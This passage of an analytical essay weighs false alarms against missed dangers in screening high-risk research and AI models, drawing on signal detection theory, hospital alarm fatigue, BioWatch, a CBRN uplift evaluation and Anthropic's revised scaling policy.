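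That reply is less persuasive because the decision was slow. The government issued its new policy in July 2026, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects paused until NIH had written its own requirements. By then some had been waiting for a year. Scientific societies, led by the American Society for Microbiology, had objected by letter that these projects were already under close review and that stopping them slowed work on treatments and diagnostics.

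*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that meets its definition of high-risk research, and sends work that potentially meets it to a single independent review body, which should normally decide within 90 days. Work potentially meets the definition if relevant experts would expect a listed outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". Experts could easily disagree about whether a 2% likelihood is trivial.

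Supporters see that looseness as an advantage. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes review of the grey zones because no list can anticipate everything biology will produce. Infectious disease experts in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) worry that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urges agencies to adopt defined, objective criteria, which would at least make it possible to test whether two reviewers of the same project reach the same answer.

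The policy lets the review body audit a random sample of up to 25% of the projects that researchers have declared free of concern. If it publishes the results, outsiders could estimate how many projects of concern the screening missed, which none of the earlier counts allows. The executive order also calls for public information about stopped projects, where the law permits, so future arguments may rely less on leaked letters and a campaign group's tally.

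### What the select agent rules cost

US law treats certain pathogens and toxins, known as "select agents", as the most dangerous. After someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress passed two laws that required laboratories to register these materials and researchers to pass background checks. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez, Veloso and colleagues, 2010) is the best attempt to measure the harm to a whole field. It looks for the laws' effects in the scientific literature.

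They collected papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus from before and after 2002. They counted papers, authors and newcomers, and traced which institutions published together. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that the rules didn't cover. They also divided the number of papers by the research money awarded.

The field grew despite the rules. After 2002, more papers appeared, more researchers wrote them, and more institutions worked together. But authors also joined and left the field faster, which didn't happen in research on *Klebsiella*. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but fell in anthrax research that didn't require live, virulent bacteria. That decline is odd, because the rules on possessing dangerous material should have affected this work least. Perhaps researchers became wary of the whole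 subject.

The largest effect was a drop in the number of papers produced per million dollars, which Dias and colleagues describe as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of the research. At a fivefold increase, money that once paid for 50 papers would pay for 10.

Screening probably caused only part of this. The government greatly increased biodefence funding after 2001, and some of the money went to secure buildings and to vaccine and drug development, which produce few papers. Papers also appear years after the grants that pay for them, so a sudden rise in funding temporarily makes a field look less productive. *Klebsiella* research had no comparable rise in funding, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the money. The two- to fivefold increase in cost per paper is best read as an upper limit on the effect of the rules.

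The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory who had authorised access to the bacterium, sent the anthrax letters. He died before any trial, and a National Research Council panel later found that the genetic evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, screening by field would have flagged Ivins along with all his harmless colleagues, and investigators would have needed other information to tell him apart from them.

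### Base rates and costs that the record supports

None of these programmes measured a base rate, but the share of cases that a programme flags does set a limit on it. If b is the base rate and h the hit rate, true alarms make up b × h of all cases. They can't outnumber the alarms as a whole, so:

b ≤ share flagged ÷ h

The table applies this to three of the programmes. The numbers of cases are approximate, and "danger" means whatever the programme was looking for.

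| Programme | Share flagged | Highest base rate if it catches every danger | If it catches one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH departmental review, 2017–2022 | about 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Patent secrecy orders, 2024 | about 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 130 |
| NIH review, 2025 | about 1 in 240 | 1 in 240 | 1 in 24 |

The share of projects flagged differs by a factor of more than 300 between the two NIH reviews, although they covered the same agency's research within a few years of each other. Most of the difference comes from the definitions, since the earlier review looked only for enhanced pandemic pathogens. So a regulator who treats the share of projects flagged as the share that are dangerous is mostly measuring the wording of the rule.

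These limits apply to all the research an agency handles. The limit for infectious disease, where nearly all of the 2025 flags fell, would be several times higher. The true rates could be far lower than any of these limits, because no public record from these programmes identifies a weapons project that the screening caught. Secrecy may have hidden some catches and deterrence may have prevented some attempts, but neither would bring the rate for all research close to one in two. A base rate of 1 in 10,000 for all research is consistent with the record, while a rate much above 1 in 100 would be possible only if the 2025 review, despite its breadth, missed most of the danger.

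The effects of being flagged also varied widely. A flagged person waited an average of 15 days when the government ran the check well and 67 days when it didn't. After 2014, a flagged project could be delayed for three years, and in 2025 for one year. A secret patent may never be published.

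## How many false alarms is one caught danger worth?

A false alarm that delays a student by 15 days is easier to accept than one that stops a project for three years. How many false alarms we should accept also depends on the value of catching a danger. Signal detection theory combines these harms and benefits with the base rate to find the best threshold.

### Where to put the threshold

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived the formula in 1954. Swets and colleagues recommend it in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* for setting the threshold in yes-or-no diagnoses. If b is the base rate:

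best criterion = ((1 − b) ÷ b) × ((benefit of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (benefit of a hit + cost of a miss))

The criterion is the likelihood ratio of a score exactly at the threshold, which is how many times more common that score is among dangerous cases than among harmless ones. If the criterion is 10, a case should set off the alarm only if its score is at least ten times more common among dangerous cases.

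The first part of the formula, (1 − b) ÷ b, is the number of harmless cases for each dangerous one, so the rarer the danger, the stronger the evidence has to be. The top of the second part is what we lose by flagging a harmless case instead of leaving it alone, and a bigger loss also calls for stronger evidence. The bottom is what we gain by flagging a dangerous case instead of missing it, and a bigger gain justifies acting on weaker evidence. We should count each gain or loss only once. If the deaths from an attack count as a loss from a miss, preventing them can't also count as a gain from a hit.

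The base rate alone can greatly change the best threshold. Swets and colleagues describe early blood tests for HIV, which doctors used on groups ranging from low-risk blood donors, with about 30 infections per 100,000 people, to visitors to methadone clinics, with about 45,000 per 100,000. If the benefits and costs are the same for every group, the best threshold falls from about 3,000 for the donors to nearly 1 for the clinic visitors. In practice, the tests had the same threshold for everyone.

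### What 556 false alarms cost

In the earlier example of 100,000 research projects, the test caught 9 of the 10 dangerous projects and raised about 5,000 false alarms, or 556 for each catch. If each false alarm does 1 unit of harm, and catching a dangerous project instead of missing it brings V units of benefit, then responding to every alarm brings 9 × V units of benefit and does about 5,000 units of harm. The benefit is greater than the harm only if V is more than about 556.

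The government could do better than break even with a different threshold. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the best threshold is where the likelihood ratio equals 9,999 ÷ V, which is about 18 if V is 556. If the scores follow bell curves, the likelihood ratio at the current threshold is only 1.7. Raising the threshold until the ratio reaches 18 would catch about 7 dangerous projects instead of 9, but it would reduce false alarms from 5,000 to about 700, for a net gain of about 3,100 units.

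The next table gives the best threshold for the same test at different values of V.

| Value of a catch, in false alarms | Best false-alarm rate | Dangerous projects caught, of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12% | 4.6 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 7.5 | 1,200 |
| 10,000 | 7% | 9.3 | 7,200 |
| 100,000 | 25% | 9.9 | 25,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 54% | 9.99 | 54,000 |

No statistician can supply V. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns, 2022) calls the acceptable trade-off between the two kinds of error "an inherently subjective value judgment". The paper studies how airport security could choose which passengers get a quicker check, and it points out that officials can avoid assigning relative values to the errors by fixing one error rate.

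But fixing an error rate still implies a judgment about how many false alarms one catch is worth. A 5% false-alarm rate is the best choice for the research projects only if a catch is worth about 5,900 false alarms, so an official who picks 5% because it sounds reasonable is acting as if that were true. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, found that health care decision makers, too, are often unable or reluctant to reveal the ratio behind their decisions, or unaware of it.

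### The smoke detector principle

The best case for tolerating many false alarms comes from evolutionary medicine. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) explains why the body so often responds with panic, vomiting or pain when there is no danger.

Suppose an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If running away gives complete protection, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is greater than 100 ÷ 10,000, or 1%. An animal that runs from noises with barely more than a 1% chance of being a lion will be wrong about 99 times out of 100 and still be better off than one that stays put. Nesse recalls in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry* that he could not at first believe his calculations.

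The lion example is a special case of the formula. Running burns 100 calories whether or not there is a lion, so a hit saves 9,900 calories compared with a miss, as much as 99 false alarms waste. A high share of false alarms therefore does not by itself show that an alarm is badly set. Critics of broad proxies who point only to that share leave out how much a hit saves.

The principle applies when responding takes little effort, a miss does great harm and the animal can't be sure whether the danger is real. Better information reduces the number of false alarms without making the animal less safe. The 1% figure also assumes that running away gives complete protection. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Nesse gives a more general rule that responding is worthwhile if it does less harm than it is expected to prevent. If running away works only half the time, it is worthwhile only if the chance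 of a lion is greater than 2%.

Stopping a research project may protect people much less than running away protects an animal from danger, because another laboratory can often do the same work. If stopping the project prevents only a tenth of the harm, responding to the alarms is worthwhile only when the full harm is at least about 5,560 times the harm done by a false alarm.

The conditions sometimes fail even in the body. *Cytokine storms, evolution and COVID-19* describes how an immune response, usually a minor burden, can occasionally overshoot and injure the patient. *Evolutionary psychiatry* points out that our defences evolved in a more dangerous world and now cause much needless suffering.

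The thresholds are also set differently. Natural selection adjusted the animal's response over a great many lion attacks. A regulator has no attacks with AI-designed weapons to learn from and has to choose the threshold by judgement.

The regulator's choice also affects people unequally, since everybody shares the protection but the delay falls on scientists and patients.

### Lost medicine and imagined catastrophes

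One objection is that people also die when medicine is delayed. Suppose that one project in 100 leads to a treatment that saves 100 lives a year, so delaying a project by a year causes one death on average. If each false alarm delays a project by 67 days, the average for Visas Mantis checks in 2003, then 556 false alarms cause about 102 deaths. At the 15-day average of late 2004, they cause about 23.

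Most dangerous projects would probably never lead to an attack, even if nobody stopped them. If one in 1,000 led to an attack, that attack would have to kill about 102,000 people for the screening to break even with the longer delay, or about 23,000 with the shorter one. A pandemic could kill far more people than that, but a chemical attack probably would not.

These lives belong in the formula as part of the harm from a false alarm. Karnofsky accepts this, because he wants the expected damage that precautions prevent to outweigh their downsides, including delays and restrictions on beneficial uses of AI. The objection is a good argument for faster reviews and a higher threshold. It would rule out screening altogether only if the delays did more harm than the catches prevented at every threshold.

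Critics can also object that the harm is speculative, because nobody has data on attacks with a weapon that doesn't exist. The value of a catch is therefore a guess, and the best false-alarm rate depends heavily on it. In the table above, the best rate rises from 0.12% if a catch is worth 100 false alarms to 25% if it is worth 100,000.

One reply is to work backwards, as in the example of delayed medicine, and ask how large the harm would have to be to justify the false alarms. People who can't agree on an estimate may still agree that it is above or below this break-even point. Another reply is to keep the estimate close to past events. Karnofsky mostly considers abilities that at least some human experts already have, and asks what would happen if many more people could use them. He bases his estimate of the damage from a biological weapon on the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost trillions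 of dollars. This makes the size of the harm less speculative, but its probability is still a guess.

The most awkward objection is that a large enough imagined harm would justify any alarm. If catching one danger is worth a million false alarms, the government should flag more than half of all projects, and at a high enough value it should flag all of them.

But an argument that the harm is large enough to justify every alarm would make the test pointless. In the original example, the test missed one dangerous project among about 94,991 that it didn't flag. If a catch is worth more than about 95,000 false alarms, and the government can't change the threshold, it should respond to the unflagged projects too.

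We can also imagine catastrophic harm from either choice. Stopping a virology project might prevent a terrible pandemic, or it might prevent the vaccine that would have ended one. The size of the catastrophe then doesn't settle the question, and we have to ask how much more likely one outcome is than the other. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because somebody may have good reasons to think the weapon is more likely than the vaccine. But the decision would then depend on those reasons, which other people could examine.

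### Different responses need different evidence

US aviation officials once considered a detector for plastic explosives in luggage that would catch 95% of bombs and falsely flag 5% of harmless bags. According to Swets and colleagues, it would have raised about 5 million false alarms for each bomb it found. If each alarm led to a $10 search, finding one bomb would cost $50 million, which might be worth it to save an airliner. If each alarm delayed a flight at a cost of $10,000, finding one would cost $50 billion.

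The HIV tests had a similar problem. Their makers had chosen the thresholds for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood. The thresholds stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people, although a false alarm in diagnosis means further tests for somebody who isn't infected.

Doctors often match a treatment to the strength of the evidence. The National Academies give the example of a patient who may have a blood clot in the lung but can't have the definitive test because of an allergy. Many physicians say they would start anti-clotting drugs if the chance of a clot were as low as 5% to 10%. They would accept 9 to 19 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

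The same approach works for an alarm about an AI model. Suppose a dangerous model would cause $10 billion in expected damage if nobody responded. The costs and benefits in this table are invented, but they show how much the required evidence can vary.

| Response | Cost | Damage prevented if the model is dangerous | Chance of danger needed | False alarms accepted per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
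| Further test | $5 million | $5 billion | 0.1% | 999 |
| Stronger security | $100 million | $2 billion | 5% | 19 |
| Blocking biology requests | $1 billion | $5 billion | 20% | 4 |
| Halting the release | $8 billion | $10 billion | 80% | 0.25 |

A further test prevents nothing by itself, so the table assumes that it would lead to effective safeguards about half the time.

Suppose 1% of new models are dangerous, and an alarm from a broad proxy only doubles the odds of danger. An alarm then raises the chance of danger to about 2%, which justifies a further test but none of the other responses. An alarm from a proxy with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would raise it to about 15%, which would also justify stronger security. Halting the release would still need much better evidence.

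Under these assumptions, even a 1% chance of danger justifies a further test, so the developer should test models by default. The proxy would then be useful mainly for exempting weak models from that test, because a low score can reduce the estimated chance of danger to below 0.1%.

Swets and colleagues suggest setting two or three thresholds when several responses are available. A developer could run a further test at a low score, strengthen security at a higher one, and wait for the test results before deciding whether to block requests. But a second test doesn't always provide enough evidence for a drastic step. When companies screened employees for HIV, in a population where about 0.3% were infected, someone who tested positive on both the screening test and the more conclusive follow-up had only a 13% chance of being infected.

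### Limits from damage and from past plots

Karnofsky uses damage to decide which AI capabilities deserve advance commitments to costly precautions. He looks for threats with a "nontrivial likelihood" of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a "substantial likelihood" of one costing more than $10 billion. If we take the first phrase to mean 1% and the second to mean 10%, each threshold comes to $1 billion in expected damage.

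That is a tenth of the damage assumed in the table, so each response would need a chance of danger ten times as high. A further test would need a 1% chance, and stronger security a 50% chance. Blocking requests or halting the release would cost more than it could save. Karnofsky similarly argues that developers can take light precautions as soon as a risk seems somewhat plausible, but need stronger evidence for more burdensome ones.

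*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) bases its limits on how often past plots succeeded. Amazon and its partner Nemesys Insights published the framework in July 2026, and it covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In their study, people with little or no relevant scientific training wrote 527 sets of attack plans, some with an unreleased AI model and some with only the internet. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones were written with the AI model.

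The model exceeds the threshold only if it meets several criteria at once. Plans made with it must be materially better than plans made without it, and experts must think the plans made with it would succeed often enough. Gupta and colleagues based the second criterion on databases of real plots and thefts. For example, 214 of 387 chemical plots led to the use of a chemical agent and 11 caused at least 100 casualties, so the researchers set the limits at 55% and 3%.

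| Weapon | Past cases | Limit for delivery | Plans with the model | Limit for 100 or more casualties | Plans with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 plots | 55% | 11% | 3% | 11% |
| Biological | 89 plots | 26% | 7% | 4% | 2.6% |
| Radiological | 42 plots | 7% | 23% | 2% | 21% |
| Nuclear | 23 thefts or transfers | 17% (smuggling the material) | 8% | none | none |

Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only for the radiological plans, the only ones that exceeded both limits. One advantage of these limits is that the developer can't adjust them to suit its own model. Oddly, though, the chemical and biological plans would both have reached the radiological limits, because the limit is lowest where past attackers failed most often.

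Some of the limits are based on very few cases. None of the biological or radiological plots caused 100 casualties, so Gupta and colleagues used smaller attacks to set what they call reasonable upper bounds of 4% for biological plots and 2% for radiological ones. The rule of three gives about 3% and 7%, so 2% is too low to be a true upper bound for radiological plots. The model would have exceeded a 7% limit too. A larger problem is that these success rates don't measure the losses from a false alarm or a miss, so they can't show whether a response is worthwhile.

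Gupta and colleagues separate early signals from confirmed risk. Experts rated some of the model's instructions as expert-level for all four kinds of weapon, but that signal led to a finding of material uplift for only one. The developer responded with extra training and content filters aimed at the radiological problem, then retested the model and found it no longer exceeded the thresholds. This response needed less evidence than cancelling the release would have, because it was much narrower.

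Past plots can't provide a success rate for a weapon that nobody has invented. Karnofsky's approach still works for such a weapon, since a pandemic gives some idea of the possible damage, but someone has to estimate the probability. He suggests asking panels of experts and skilled forecasters, and wants the public to have a say in which possible catastrophes justify costly precautions.

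## Do people stop responding to alarms that are usually false?

The false alarms produced by the thresholds in the previous section are worth accepting only if someone acts on the true alarms. After many alarms that needed no action, people may respond more slowly or weakly, which is called alarm fatigue. Most of the research on it comes from hospitals, where monitors sound all day and a patient can die if staff miss an alarm.

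### Alarms at the bedside

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced about 2.6 million alarms in 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. Each bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes.

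Four nurse researchers checked 12,671 alarms for six serious disturbances of heart rhythm against the patient's other readings and medical records. For example, they counted an alarm as false if the monitor signalled that the heart had stopped but the blood pressure trace continued as normal. By these rules, 88.8% of the alarms were false. A patient can set off a false alarm just by brushing their teeth. Many true alarms also needed no action. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

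Drew and colleagues also describe a patient who died in 2010 after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators partly blamed alarm fatigue. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, a recent interview study of intensive care nurses, cites figures from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. The Commission reported 98 alarm-related injuries, 80 of them fatal, for January 2009 to June 2012. Staff do miss alarms that matter, but these counts can't show whether earlier false alarms were the reason.

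In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They counted an alarm as actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. In intensive care, 87.1% of alarms about a patient's condition were non-actionable, and on an ordinary ward 99.0% were. The researchers then timed how long nurses took to enter or look into the room when a potentially critical alarm went off with no clinician present.

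| Non-actionable alarms from the same child in the past two hours | Intensive care: median response | Intensive care: time by which nurses had answered 90% | Ward: median response | Ward: time by which nurses had answered 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

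In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long after 80 or more useless alarms as after fewer than 30, though only 27 of the alarms studied came after 80 or more useless ones. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower.

This pattern fits alarm fatigue, but there may be other explanations. A child whose monitor sounds 80 times in two hours may be sicker than the others, and the nurse may be busier. The sample was too small for Bonafide and colleagues to adjust for either. The nurses may also have guessed sensibly, because if a loose sensor caused the last 80 alarms, it probably caused the next one too. They had little other information, since the text message the system sent to a nurse's phone contained only the room number and the word "monitor".

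A larger 2017 study from the same hospital is more favorable to the nurses. The researchers filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children over 551 hours. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, or about one in 235. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's own summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, gives an average response time of seven minutes overall but under one minute for actionable alarms. The nurses seem to have been good at predicting which alarms mattered. But 50 actionable alarms are too few to show how often nurses miss a real emergency.

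Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that, in the same study, nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes and the others in 8.8. Fatigue that builds up over years would explain that difference, but so would experienced nurses' better judgement about what can wait. Responses also slowed by 15% with each hour of a shift, which compounds to about three times as long after eight hours. Ordinary tiredness could explain some of that. According to HealthExec, the researchers concluded that long-term exposure to alarms may matter more than exposure in the last couple of hours.

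Recent reviews add more evidence about how nurses feel than about which alarms they miss. *Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses* pooled a small number of studies and found a correlation of 0.55 between alarm fatigue and burnout, which doesn't establish which one causes the other. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* links alarms to stress and poor sleep, and cites a study in which training nurses to adjust alarms to individual patients reduced both fatigue and false alarms. Several studies have found that more than 60% of alarms get no timely response. If nine alarms in ten need no action, ignoring six in ten may do no harm, as long as nurses still respond to the ones that need action.

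### Lost credibility and matched responses

Shlomo Breznitz studied how people respond to false alarms in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He warned volunteers that they would receive an electric shock, cancelled the threat, and later warned them again. They showed less fear the second time. He argued that a false alarm makes the warning system less credible, so people react less to the next warning even though the danger is the same.

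In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave people a demanding task and interrupted it with true and false alarms. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability. If they expected a quarter of the alarms to be true, they responded to about a quarter. Most of the rest responded to every alarm or to none.

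Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones, even though it feels reasonable. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true, responding to an alarm takes 1 unit of effort, and catching a danger saves 10. Responding to all 100 takes 100 units and saves 250, a net gain of 150. Matching means responding to 25 at random, which catches about six dangers, for a net gain of roughly 38. If each response took more than 2.5 units, the average saving per alarm, it would be best to ignore them all.

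Matching could also undo the advantage of a low threshold. In the earlier example of 100,000 research projects, 9 of about 5,009 alarms were true. Officials who matched their response to that rate would investigate 9 alarms. If they picked them at random, they would have about a one in 60 chance of finding a dangerous project. The strictest threshold in the last section's table gave about 125 alarms, 4 or 5 of them true. Officials who investigated 4 or 5 of those at random would have about a one in six chance. They would therefore catch more dangerous projects with the strictest threshold, even though it flags fewer of them. This is an extreme case, because real officials would look at the alarms before choosing which to investigate.

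People respond to an alarm's silence as well as its sound. In *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (2004), Joachim Meyer calls acting when the alarm sounds "compliance" and relaxing when it is silent "reliance". A night guard who ignores the door alarm after many false ones has stopped complying, while one who skips his rounds because the alarm is quiet is relying on it. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley found that false alarms weakened both, although we might expect false alarms to weaken only compliance and misses to weaken only reliance.

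Relying too much on the silence of an alarm about AI may be as serious a problem as failing to comply with its warnings. A regulator who trusts a test of general research skill might never look at a biological design tool, because the tool wouldn't set off the alarm.

### Tornado warnings and air traffic

People outside hospitals don't always become less responsive, and the evidence on tornado warnings is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false warnings. With other factors held constant, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher where that share was one standard deviation higher.

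JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto reached a different conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). They surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the country are false, but the residents thought the warnings were more accurate than that, and their guesses about false alarms didn't correlate with their own county's record. The county's record didn't predict whether people said they took shelter, either. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to say they took shelter.

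Casualties are the better measure, since people may misremember or overstate what they do in a storm. But Lim and colleagues' results make Simmons and Sutter's finding harder to explain. If people don't know how often local warnings are false, it's unclear how the false-alarm record changes what they do. They may react to memorable experiences without being able to estimate a percentage. Alternatively, places with many false warnings may be more dangerous for reasons that the regression didn't fully control for, such as weaker housing. I therefore consider the effect on casualties plausible but not settled.

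Air traffic controllers showed almost no tendency to disregard alarms because many were false. Wickens and colleagues examined 495 alerts that two aircraft were on course to pass too close together, in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009). Nearly half the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but they showed no sign of ignoring true ones or responding more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, because they could see the conflict developing on their screens.

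Unlike the nurses, who received one-word text messages, the controllers could check the danger for themselves. This probably explains much of the difference between the studies. Frequent false alarms do the most damage when the alarm is the only information people have.

### BioWatch

BioWatch, a US system for detecting airborne pathogens, is a closer match to an alarm about AI and weapons because its alarms are rare, they go to officials, and the danger is a mass-casualty attack. The Department of Homeland Security launched it in 2003 and placed air samplers in more than 30 metropolitan areas. Laboratories test the filters for the DNA of dangerous pathogens. After a positive result, local, state and federal officials confer about what to do.

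In *Biosurveillance* (2015), the Government Accountability Office counted 149 positive results from 2003 through 2014, none of which came from an attack. They usually came from naturally occurring pathogens or harmless relatives of those pathogens. If future alarms resemble past ones, we can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that no more than about 2% will come from attacks.

The department disputed that these were false alarms. Alexander Garza, its chief medical officer, wrote in 2012 that BioWatch had never had a false positive, because the laboratories had correctly identified the DNA. That is a fair defence of the laboratories, but a mayor deciding whether to evacuate a city needs to know if somebody released the pathogen on purpose.

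David Willman reported in the *Los Angeles Times* article *The biodefender that cries wolf* (2012) that local officials had never ordered an evacuation or handed out emergency medicine because of a BioWatch alarm. We can't conclude from this that false alarms made them less responsive. There were 149 alarms over 12 years in more than 30 areas, so the average area had one about every two and a half years. Officials may also have wanted further evidence from the start, in which case their response never declined. Their caution was reasonable, since the Government Accountability Office found that the department lacked reliable information about whether BioWatch could detect an attack.

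BioWatch suggests that even an infrequent alarm can have little influence. If it has never been right, and a mistaken response would be very disruptive, officials will wait for better evidence. Waiting does little harm if confirmation takes hours, but confirming that an AI model is dangerous can take months.

### From the bedside to the boardroom

Alarm fatigue at the hospital bedside is a poor guide to how people will respond to alarms about AI models, because those alarms are rare and go to committees. A bed in Drew and colleagues' study produced 20 audible alarms in under three hours. A regulator would get 20 alarms in a year if 20 leading models came out that year and each set off one.

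Filters on users' requests raise alarms far more often, but they block requests automatically, so nobody has to stay alert for each one. False alarms lead to complaints instead. Karnofsky mentions in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's staff have to deal with customers' feedback about them and decide who should be exempt from the filters.

A committee is more likely to gradually change what it counts as an alarm, or what it thinks an alarm requires. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how this happened at NASA. After several space shuttle flights, engineers found damage to the seals in the booster rockets. Engineers and managers repeatedly examined the damage rather than ignoring it. But the shuttle had come back safely each time, so they came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk and gave reasons for continuing to fly. In 1986 a seal failed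 and seven astronauts died.

Drew and colleagues note that hospital staff sometimes silence alarms from the central station without checking the patient, or disable them permanently.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy is the most prominent case of a developer weakening its required response to an alarm. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

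| What a model can do | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic keeps ASL-3 or better |
| Help moderately resourced teams make more dangerous weapons | stricter safeguards, with a pause or slowdown if they aren't ready | ASL-3-level protections for more kinds of use; stronger security becomes a recommendation to the whole industry |
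| Automate entry-level AI research | a written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | no separate threshold |
| Dramatically speed up AI progress | stricter safeguards, with a pause or slowdown if they aren't ready | published safety goals and an externally reviewed risk report |

Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals that it calls public but non-binding. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

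Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that governments have moved slowly on AI safety and that one company may be unable to meet the strictest security standards alone.

Another of Anthropic's reasons is that the alarms were inconclusive. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, but it found itself in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but it can't show that the risk is high either. A longer laboratory trial that it supported didn't settle the question.

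Karnofsky's example is the alarm of May 2025, when Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards. More than nine months later, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks that if it slowed down alone on evidence like that, others would probably see it as "crying wolf". He is predicting how governments and competitors would react, so his claim is closer to the research on public warnings than to the research on nurses. Breznitz's experiments make it plausible, but Lim and colleagues' surveys suggest that the public, at least, may not track false alarms so closely.

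He also says that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have badly damaged the business, and that he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls. Still, an alarm has a serious weakness if responding to it would badly hurt the people who decide whether it has gone off. They have a strong reason to decide that it hasn't, and an outsider who sees no alarm can't tell whether the model is safe or they gave in to the pressure.

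### How critics read the change

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say they reacted negatively to the policy at first and became more positive as they studied it. But they think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign that the company took a danger seriously and might have prompted others to act, while a report in which the company admits an unacceptable risk but defends the release won't have the same effect. They also worry that companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's will weaken their commitments without adding the new reports that Anthropic's policy adds.

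But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because a footnote in the old policy let it lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company won't keep. Their remaining complaint is that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports.

Chris Painter of METR, who reviewed an early draft, told *TIME* that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models (Slashdot, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026). He also warned of a "frog-boiling" effect (Engadget, *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*). The worry is that a company can justify each small concession until it has accepted a danger it would once have refused.

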